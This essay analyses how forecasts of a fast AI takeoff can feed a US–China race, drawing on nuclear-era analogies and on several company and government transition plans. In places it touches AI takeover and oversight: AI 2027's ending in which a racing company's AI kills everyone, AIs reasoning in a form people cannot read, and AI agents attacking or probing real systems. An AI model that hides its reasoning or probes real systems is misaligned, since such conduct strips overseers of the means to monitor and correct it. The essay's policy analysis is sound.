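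This is decent evidence that companies and politicians use the race to resist regulation, but weaker evidence against takeoff forecasts, because people can want to win a race without expecting a fast takeoff. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the Trump administration's July 2025 plan, "Winning the AI Race", promises overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to the dominant country. A government could believe that about a technology that took decades to mature, as electricity did.

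### From a fast takeoff to a reason to race

A lead of a few months matters more in a faster takeoff (see the section on followers). Abiri's main evidence against durable leads is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That shows how quickly followers catch up now, but it is much weaker evidence about a takeoff in which the leader keeps its best models private. So this step of the argument is fairly sound, although nobody knows whether a few months would be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

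The argument that a decisive lead justifies racing is much weaker. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that make the United States want to race also make a race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage and governments care most about survival, a country about to lose the race has a reason to attack first. The race would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. Even if the winner kept control, the race would make it more likely that liberal democracy is undermined.

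Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes the same danger in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. If the United States were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider striking American data centers. But if both governments saw this coming, he adds, they might make a deal instead. A forecast of fast takeoff therefore supports racing only when combined with other beliefs, mainly that the winner could control its AI and that rivals would not agree to slow down. Alexander and his colleagues expect a fast takeoff and recommend Plan A, the US–China deal, to avoid it.

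Racing speeds up takeoff in the models discussed earlier, but companies that are already racing have little room to go faster. In Gan's example, a forecast that frightened all three racing companies into raising their research share to the maximum would shorten takeoff only from 18 months to 14.6. A forecast that persuaded governments to abandon a common rule would shorten it from 69 months to 18. A forecast could therefore do far more harm by discouraging agreements than by making companies try harder. Investors might matter about as much as the companies, since doubling the stock of chips at the start of takeoff would shorten it to 14.4 months.

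The overall effect could still be small, because it is the product of the effects at each step. Suppose that raising a published forecast by 10 percentage points makes governments 3 points less likely to adopt a common rule, and that the rule would cut the chance of a fast takeoff by 60 points. That chance then rises by 1.8 points, compared with 6 in the example with the gradual reaction. Nobody has measured the real figure, and one report among many would presumably have less influence than a forecast everyone believed.

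### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued from fast takeoff to racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI to automate AI research by about 2027 and then to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, so he wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, with much tighter security at AI companies and eventually a government-led project.

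Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. He argued that a country one or two years ahead would have time to slow down at the most dangerous point, while a country only a month or two ahead would not. This makes his recommendation more defensible than a plain call to go faster. But the safety argument depends on the leader using its lead to slow down, and readers could easily adopt his advice about getting ahead while ignoring his advice about slowing down.

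*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, also describes a takeoff of about a year and a close contest with China. In one of its two endings, the leading American company keeps racing because China is only months behind, and its AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say in a footnote that they are not attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events they depict will not happen. Alexander wants the story to help prevent them. In the story, researchers let their AIs reason in a form that people cannot read, and he hopes that real researchers who face the same choice will remember that it doomed humanity in the story.

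But an author's intentions don't determine how people react. The plot is largely about competition with China, and in the ending where humanity survives, the American AI is safe and the Chinese one is not. A reader could conclude that the most important thing is for America to win.

Readers could also mistake the story for a median forecast. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, explained that the scenario takes the most plausible next step each time, so it leaves out the surprises that usually cause delays. As far as he knew, nobody associated with the project expected events to go as fast as the story. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. None is likely enough to belong in the story, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens. Harms concluded that people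 should push hard to slow AI down, since there was a decent chance of having decades to prepare.

### What the two texts changed

Both texts reached influential people. The evidence that they changed anyone's decisions is much thinner.

| Documented | What remains a guess |
|---|---|
| Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027* | That it changed any policy |
| Ivanka Trump publicly recommended *Situational Awareness* in September 2024 | That it influenced her father's administration |
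| A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program for AGI in November 2024 | That Aschenbrenner's essays prompted it |
| Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported had more than $1.5 billion by August 2025 | That it caused anyone to build more data centers |
| Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, and its authors gave a talk at OpenAI | That OpenAI changed its plans |

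Vance's case shows how hard these effects are to interpret. When the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *AI 2027* may have strengthened his fear of losing a race, or it may have made him take a pause more seriously than he otherwise would have. His views on regulation probably didn't come from the scenario, since he had already warned an international summit in Paris against excessive AI regulation in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* was published.

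The commission made its recommendation five months after *Situational Awareness* was published, but this timing is weak evidence of influence because the commission has studied competition with China since 2000. Investors in Aschenbrenner's fund acted on his forecast, but the fund's $1.5 billion is only about 0.2% of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026, and buying existing shares doesn't directly pay for new chips. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm claims that the United States bet on AGI because it could not risk losing the race to China. To show this, he would need evidence of how the companies and officials made their decisions.

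An older case has better evidence. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence, had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's account carries some weight because he co-founded OpenAI, though he also had a reason to enjoy crediting a critic. If he is right, warnings about superintelligence helped start some of the companies now racing to build it.

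### The German bomb and the missile gap

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts two nuclear cases in which people raced because of a mistaken forecast about a rival. In the first, Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort, because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years and the country needed the resources elsewhere. The American project continued, and it also helped the Soviet Union get nuclear weapons sooner, because Soviet spies stole its secrets.

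In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might be able to win a war with a first strike. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead, but they had been sidelined by the experts who thought it was.

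Both cases differ from the bank run in that the predicted enemy lead never appeared. The belief that the weapons would arrive soon did come true, because the countries that acted on the false forecast built them. Similarly, an American race to stop China from reaching superintelligence first could make takeoff faster even if the forecast of a Chinese lead was wrong.

The Bulletin article accepts that the scientists were right to support the project in 1942, given what they knew. If Germany had been close to a bomb, keeping quiet would have been a disaster. The stronger criticism is that the project outlasted its justification. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no bomb within reach, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. The United States similarly deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile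 gap did not exist, so correcting a forecast may not stop a race that the forecast started.

This mistake could be more likely with AI than with missiles, because satellites can photograph missiles but not software. The Bulletin article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that countries can easily fake advances in AI and that others may spend heavily to match capabilities that nobody has.

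### What silence would cost

A warning can also slow AI development. The employees who called for pacing in July 2026 cited rapid AI progress as a reason to slow it, and Amodei did the same two months later. Neither appeal has yet slowed research much. The training pauses of 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents attacked or probed real systems, which suggests that companies respond more readily to events than to forecasts.

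If the danger of a fast takeoff is real, hiding it also leaves people less prepared. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% if forecasters say nothing. An unprepared-for fast takeoff has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a slow one is safe, so the overall risk of catastrophe is 30%. Publishing the forecast encourages racing and raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 65%, but it also leads governments and researchers to prepare, which cuts the chance that a fast takeoff ends in catastrophe to 40%. The overall risk falls to 26%. In this example, publishing would increase the risk only if it raised the chance of a fast takeoff above 75%.

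Those numbers are invented, and someone who thinks preparation would achieve little could reverse the result. But silence from outside forecasters would have little effect on the AI companies, which have their own forecasts based on data that outsiders lack. OpenAI has been planning openly for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Silence would mainly leave legislators and the public uninformed, and most companies say they cannot slow down much without government help.

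### What forecasters can do about it

The most useful precaution is to make a separate forecast for each policy, as described in the previous section. In the example with developers who react to a forecast, the single figure *f* is unstable, but a fast takeoff remains 80% likely if developers race and 20% likely if they pace, whatever the forecaster publishes and however people respond. Both of these figures stay accurate even in the case where no single forecast can be. A government might still respond to the 80% figure by racing, but it could not claim that the forecast showed a fast takeoff to be inevitable.

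Forecasters who write scenarios can put their median dates next to the story's dates, so that officials do not plan around a faster sequence of events than the forecasters expect. They can also separate claims about rivals from claims about technology. "Takeoff could last a year" and "China is racing to superintelligence" need different evidence, and in both nuclear cases the false claim was the one about the rival.

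Another option is to give forecasts only to officials. Grunberg and Modigliani noted that a private prediction cannot affect events, but this is true only if nobody acts on it, and officials receive forecasts in order to act on them. Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. For years, the US government kept secret its information that the Soviet Union had few missiles, while the public went on believing in the missile gap.

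## What transition plans assume about takeoff and their own effect on it

A transition plan sets out what a company or government should do as AI reaches and then passes human ability. Its authors have to assume something about takeoff, and people who follow the plan may change the takeoff it was written for. Three questions help to show whether a plan would survive its own effects:

1. What speed or continuity does the plan assume?
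2. What would its own actions do to that speed?
3. Would it still work at the resulting speed?

Suppose a government has two plans to choose from. Plan 1 has an 80% chance of success if takeoff is slow and 20% if it is fast. Plan 2 has a 70% chance if takeoff is slow and 20% if it is fast. If the government treats a 60% chance of slow takeoff as fixed, Plan 1 looks better:

Plan 1: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%

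Plan 2: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%

But suppose Plan 1 includes many new data centers for safety research, which developers could also use to speed up AI, and this lowers the chance of a slow takeoff to 40%. Plan 2 includes a limit on new chips, which raises the chance to 80%. Then

Plan 1: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%

Plan 2: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

Plan 2 comes out ahead overall even though it is not better than Plan 1 at any given takeoff speed. It would still be slightly ahead if the plans had much smaller effects on speed, with Plan 1 lowering the chance of a slow takeoff by 5.5 percentage points and Plan 2 raising it by the same amount.

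### Relying on gradual progress

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. The plan sets no limit on how fast capabilities may rise "with respect to calendar time". Shah, Irpan and colleagues see a significant chance that capabilities will jump within a short time once AI automates machine-learning research, because research effort would then jump too. Progress from human-level AI to superintelligence could therefore take a few months without violating the assumption.

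Shah and colleagues' plan can tolerate surprises if they are rare, fairly small and limited to narrow skills. It could not tolerate a model that was suddenly reliable at many tasks on which its predecessor had failed completely. In the research literature, they found only a few tasks on which accuracy jumped from chance to above 90% between one model and the next. Two examples are GPT-3 on a set of math word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen to trip up language models. In both cases, training compute had grown about tenfold or more since the previous model.

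This is good evidence for continuity when developers take small steps, but it is also a reason to worry about large ones. A developer with a big training overhang could multiply its training compute by ten as soon as a pause ended. So approximate continuity depends partly on how fast developers, including Google, choose to raise their inputs.

Under the plan, AI would do more of the safety work in a fast takeoff. If AI systems do ten times as much capability research each month, they can also do ten times as much testing. Extra labor helps with tasks such as searching a model's outputs for errors, but some evidence takes calendar time to arrive. Shah and colleagues value releasing models in stages because millions of users find abilities that the developer missed. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the second half of the capability scale takes 2.9 months. If users needed two months to find out what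 a new model can do, that half would allow only one round of discovery.

*We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions on which Google's plan depends and objects that the plan would fail if any one of them did. The post still rates the plan as the best from any frontier company. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be 43%. A faster takeoff could make several of them less likely to hold at once, and if each had only an 80% chance, the combined chance would be 17%.

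Google's plan doesn't address its own effect on the speed of takeoff. Shah and colleagues leave governance aside, though they warn that if one incautious developer races ahead, "restraint from other developers may not accomplish very much". Restraint may do little to slow takeoff, but Google can also speed it up, and the plan doesn't limit how quickly the company adds chips or automates its research.

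It is a mistake for a plan to rely on a gradual takeoff while helping to speed takeoff up. Google's plan avoids the plainest form of this mistake because it doesn't assume a slow takeoff. OpenAI came closer to making it. In 2023 the company hoped for a slow takeoff with few spare chips, and a year later Altman was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars to make more chips.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are skeptical of predictions of superintelligence, assume a different kind of gradual change. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. In slides on the paper, Narayanan divides the process into the invention of new methods, their development into products, and the spread of those products, and stresses the large gap between models and useful products. An Aalborg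 University course on AI governance summarizes the expected pace as gradual change over decades. In a follow-up post, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

These claims concern the speed of AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict a slow takeoff as defined here, because they regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

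Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, which means making society better able to absorb attacks and accidents. They would pursue it partly by encouraging open-source AI, and they worry that restricting access would concentrate power in a few companies. They accept that these priorities conflict with what people would need to do if an uncontrollable superintelligence were possible. Encouraging open-source AI could make takeoff faster or slower (see the section on followers).

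The plan would do badly if takeoff were fast. Hospitals and power companies that are slow to adopt AI products would also be slow to adopt AI defenses, so the friction that makes AI's effects gradual would also delay resilience. Slow adoption would delay research inside AI companies much less, because they don't have to wait for customers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were already running about three times as many hours as its research staff worked. So slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in most workplaces, but a much weaker reason to expect a gradual takeoff.

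### Treating the race as fixed

Companies that expect a fast takeoff have to decide how much of the speed is due to their rivals. Anthropic's early safety policies included a promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced this with promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

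Anthropic's policy is meant to keep catastrophic risk low during "a period of rapid advances in AI capabilities". Its strictest requirements apply to models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. For AI research, the threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

Anthropic promises to delay such models in two situations:

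- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong case that its own models are safe. It will then delay until it at least matches their precautions.

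Anthropic's policy makes no such promise for a close race with a careless competitor, though the company could still choose to delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, leaders take full precautions only when they are far enough ahead, so the policy's firmest commitments apply where they require the least sacrifice. By July 2026, Anthropic had updated the policy four more times and kept the appendix that contains the promises about competitors.

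If every company reasoned this way, each could keep going because the others did. They may be right that their rivals would continue. In Gan's example, when one of three companies nearly stops, the other two lower their research share only from 50% to 35%. But a company that treats its rivals' speed as entirely outside its control ignores that reduction, along with any agreement it could have helped to reach.

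The policy's reporting schedule could also be too slow for a fast takeoff. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, AI could cross the second half of the capability scale between two reports. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses only internally poses significant extra risk, it must publish a discussion within 30 days. But by Gan's equations, AI covers the last quarter of the scale in the final month, so even that discussion could appear after takeoff was over. Anthropic's plan to log and analyze all its critical AI development activity would work better in a fast takeoff, because employees could act on the results without waiting for publication.

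*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the race between countries a similar role. It says that governments see AI as a means to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by industry "cannot change this reality". It compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It does not say how long takeoff would last, but it lists steering "a population of rapidly evolving AIs during an intelligence recursion" among the unsolved problems.

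Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to give its owner dominance, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They don't conclude that the United States should race for a monopoly. The threat of sabotage could slow takeoff without a treaty, if governments feared losing an expensive project.

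Other parts of the strategy might speed up takeoff. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced AI chips at home, mainly because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. This would give developers more chips at the start of takeoff if the new factories added to Taiwan's output rather than just replacing it. The strategy would also protect models from theft, which would make it easier for a leader to slow down but would also make its lead more valuable if it kept going at full speed.

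Deterrence works only if a rival has time to notice a dangerous project and stop it. If the signs become clear halfway up the capability scale, the rival has 2.9 months in Gan's reference case, or 2.1 if the developer started with four times as many chips. That is enough time for a cyberattack that is already prepared. Before bombing a data center, though, governments would want to agree on what they have seen, issue a warning and give the other side a chance to back down, which might take longer. The chip-building part of the strategy could therefore weaken the deterrence part.

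Another error is to treat a fast takeoff as fixed and race because of it. Among well-known texts, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* comes closest to this, although he wanted the United States to use some of its lead to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the race as fixed but look for something to restrain it. A country may be right that its rivals will race whatever it does, but it would be a mistake to assume this without asking how much they are racing in response to its own actions.

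### Counting on political will

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, instead set out four plans, labelled A to D, for different amounts of political will. Plan A requires enough will for a strong international agreement, and Plan B requires the support of the US government. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and in Plan D, only a few of its employees take the danger seriously enough.

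This makes the time available for safety work depend on what people are willing to do, so the plans avoid the error of assuming a fixed takeoff speed. It also lets people working on safety prepare for several levels of willingness at once. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes guidance for a responsible company under Plan C, including how the company should change its decisions if events differ from the expected scenario. The original roadmap is a very rough draft, but few other plans include such instructions.

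A reader could still draw the wrong lesson, that enough political will can set any speed. Suppose governments want takeoff to last ten years and have the power to limit every developer's research share. If compute keeps doubling every six months, Gan's arrival formula puts the necessary share at

50% × ((2^(18/12) − 1) ÷ (2^(120/12) − 1))² ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one chip in 600,000. No inspector could enforce that. If the stock of chips stopped growing at the start of takeoff, a research share of 3.5% would be enough. The formula is a rough guide this far from its reference case, but the difference between the two figures is large enough to matter anyway. Political will can buy a long takeoff only if governments apply it to the right input, and early enough.

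The political will to slow down also takes time to form. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the AI Futures Project's own Plan A, which asks for the same kind of agreement, several shocks comparable to the release of Claude Mythos persuade the US government that events are getting out of control. In a fast takeoff, the shocks would come closer together and leave less time to negotiate once people were persuaded. The will to slow down might therefore form with more time to spare in a slow takeoff, where it is least needed.

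Some readers of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan, wanted a forecast of how likely governments are to adopt it. One thought an honest estimate would be too low to make the plan worth discussing. Another called it a wish list and argued that only a right-wing president with firm support from his own side and some trust from the left could reach the deal it calls for. These doubts about adoption are fair, but they don't make Plan A a bad plan to have ready. A 5% chance of adoption would justify a lot of preparation if adoption greatly reduced the risk, though it would be a mistake to prepare only for Plan A.

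### Whether Plan A expects too sharp a takeoff

A critic who was a paid consultant for the AI Futures Project objects that the group accepts the idea of a sharp takeoff too readily in its scenario. The group asked for the critique but did not review it before publication. The critic agrees that a sharp takeoff is possible in principle and that AI has advanced faster than almost anyone predicted, but thinks AI's effects on the world have been underwhelming apart from AI companies' revenue.

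The critic expects that someone shown today's benchmark scores 10 or 20 years ago would have predicted a transformed world, in which AI had made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or eliminated much office work. Since that hasn't happened, anyone who predicts a sudden rise in AI's power should explain why the gap between scores and effects won't persist for another decade.

The critic offers three possible explanations for the gap. AI models may rely on memorization more than people do, so they generalize less well than their scores suggest. Companies may run into bottlenecks when they put AI to use. The critic favors the third explanation, that a large number of capable workers may still fail to make cumulative progress. Psychology, for example, has had clever and hard-working researchers for decades, but many of its findings did not replicate. The critic's median expectation is that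 the AI industry will gain power gradually, and that in 10 to 20 years control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he sympathized with the criticisms in general but not with the charge that his group had been uncritical. He has long made public forecasts, and *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* describes his 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as remarkably similar to the real 2026. He said he had overestimated how persuasive AI would be but underestimated its effect on company revenue and economic growth. He also argued that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

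Another reader doubted that the gap exists. Someone told years ago that AI would complete three-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability might have predicted roughly the revenue AI companies now earn from coding. On this view, people were surprised because they chose tests, such as math competitions, that AI could pass more easily than it could do useful work.

The charge of being uncritical is weak, because the AI Futures Project publishes its takeoff model, and some versions give a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts more than 15 years. Kokotajlo's point about internal use is also a good answer to arguments from slow adoption, since AI companies can use AI for research without persuading anyone else to. But it doesn't address the worry that a great deal of AI research might produce little overall progress. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of the companies' research, yet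 outside measures of general capability had shown no recent speedup by August 2026. If there were still no speedup after another year or two, while agents took over more of the work, the critic's view would look considerably stronger.

AI 2040 describes five centuries of scientific progress in five years and a transfer of control to AI in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a mature science. The critic thinks this is faster than almost anyone wants, and worries that by presenting it as an optimistic outcome, safety advocates could make anything slower seem politically impossible. The critic advised removing every date after the deal begins, because the right pace would depend on alignment research and on what citizens vote for.

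Similarly, a plan that assumes a race between the United States and China could make cooperation look naive. The critic expects AI to cause so much political conflict inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious even without a treaty. This could happen, but relying on it would be risky, because fear of unrest didn't stop either country from building data centers quickly in 2026.

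### Too small to matter?

Planners could defend assuming a fixed speed by arguing that one actor changes takeoff too little to matter. Two examples partly support this argument. In Gan's example, even a near-total stop by one of three companies lengthens takeoff at the frontier by only about two months. In the opening example, if Plan 1 lowered the chance of a slow takeoff by one percentage point and Plan 2 raised it by one, Plan 1 would still win by 55.4% to 50.5%. A small enough actor would therefore choose correctly by treating the speed as fixed.

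However, an actor with little effect on speed usually has little effect on safety too. Suppose a company's safety research raises the overall chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, while its race to the frontier lowers the chance of a slow takeoff by one point. Under Plan 1, that one-point drop reduces the chance of success by 0.6 points, so the company does more harm than good. Both effects are tiny, but it would be inconsistent to count one and ignore the other.

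The defense is also weaker for speeding up than for slowing down, because a company that raised its research share from 50% to 95% could by itself finish takeoff in 14.6 months instead of 18.

Rivals may then copy the company's choice. If one company's choice shifts the chance of a slow takeoff by 1.5 points and three rivals make the same choice, the total shift is six points. That reverses the ranking of the two plans, putting Plan 2 at 53% and Plan 1 at 52.4%. Companies do imitate each other. For example, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, and Baidu released open weights after DeepSeek did. They copy a practice more readily when it requires little sacrifice or brings an advantage, so rivals are more likely to imitate a company when it accelerates than when it holds back.

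People who advise governments can't treat their plans' effect on takeoff speed as negligible. Hendrycks and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the AI Futures Project all propose policies that would affect every company in a country. Even if officials will probably ignore a plan, anyone comparing plans should use the effect it would have if adopted, because its benefits also depend on adoption. For example, if there is a 2% chance that a government adopts a plan, and adoption would lower the chance of a slow takeoff by 30 percentage points, the expected effect is only 0.6 points, but the comparison should use the full 30.

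The defense does hold for some actors. A university safety group, a small charity or a company that builds products on other developers' models can reasonably plan around a speed it doesn't control. So can a follower with few chips, as long as it doesn't publish anything other developers could use. A leading company with close rivals can use the defense when it considers slowing down alone, but not when it decides whether to buy chips early, automate its research sooner or lobby against a common rule.

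### If progress stalls

All these plans should also allow for progress slowing down unintentionally. AI research might run into diminishing returns, a shortage of power or a problem nobody knows how to solve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a future in which AI does not fully automate AI research until 2045. In that future, takeoff would probably be slower than if full automation came early, and safety researchers would have had about 20 more years to prepare, but China would be about as likely as the United States to lead.

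But a stall doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. If chips piled up while researchers searched for a missing idea, the effect could be similar to that of a pause. In Gan's example, two years of uninterrupted chip growth just before the Automated Coder shorten takeoff to 6.5 months. So a government should watch the stock of chips as well as the capability of the latest models.

A stall would affect each plan differently.

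| Plan | What a stall would change | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Researchers have longer to study each level of capability | Put more into slow research that the plan leaves out, such as formal methods |
| Anthropic | Followers catch up, so promises that depend on a lead stop applying | Seek rules that bind competitors too |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's project is less threatening, but attacking it could still start a war | Require stronger evidence before sabotage, and keep tracking chips |
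| Greenblatt's Plans A to D | Frightening events become rarer, so political will may fade | Use the time to build inspection tools and prepare an agreement |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Resilience has time to work | Keep watching for automated research inside companies |

The benefits lost by restricting AI development during a stall depend on the type of restriction. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan asked whether it would cap capability or slow progress by some proportion. A cap well above current systems has almost no effect if AI never reaches it, whereas a cut in research compute slows useful work even when there is no danger. Another reader pointed out that a halt ten years ago would have prevented AlphaFold. Restrictions that last through a stall could also leave officials with powers they no longer need, so the agreement should make restrictions expire on set dates unless governments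 renew them.

Governments could instead agree in advance on what would trigger restrictions. One skeptic of superintelligence promised to support international agreements if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or created security threats far worse than those of 2026. Such triggers could help people with very different expectations agree on a policy. But the economic triggers could come too late, because AI companies might complete much of takeoff internally before the rest of the economy changed. A trigger based on the speed of AI research, such as Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year, would give more warning if outsiders could measure that speed.
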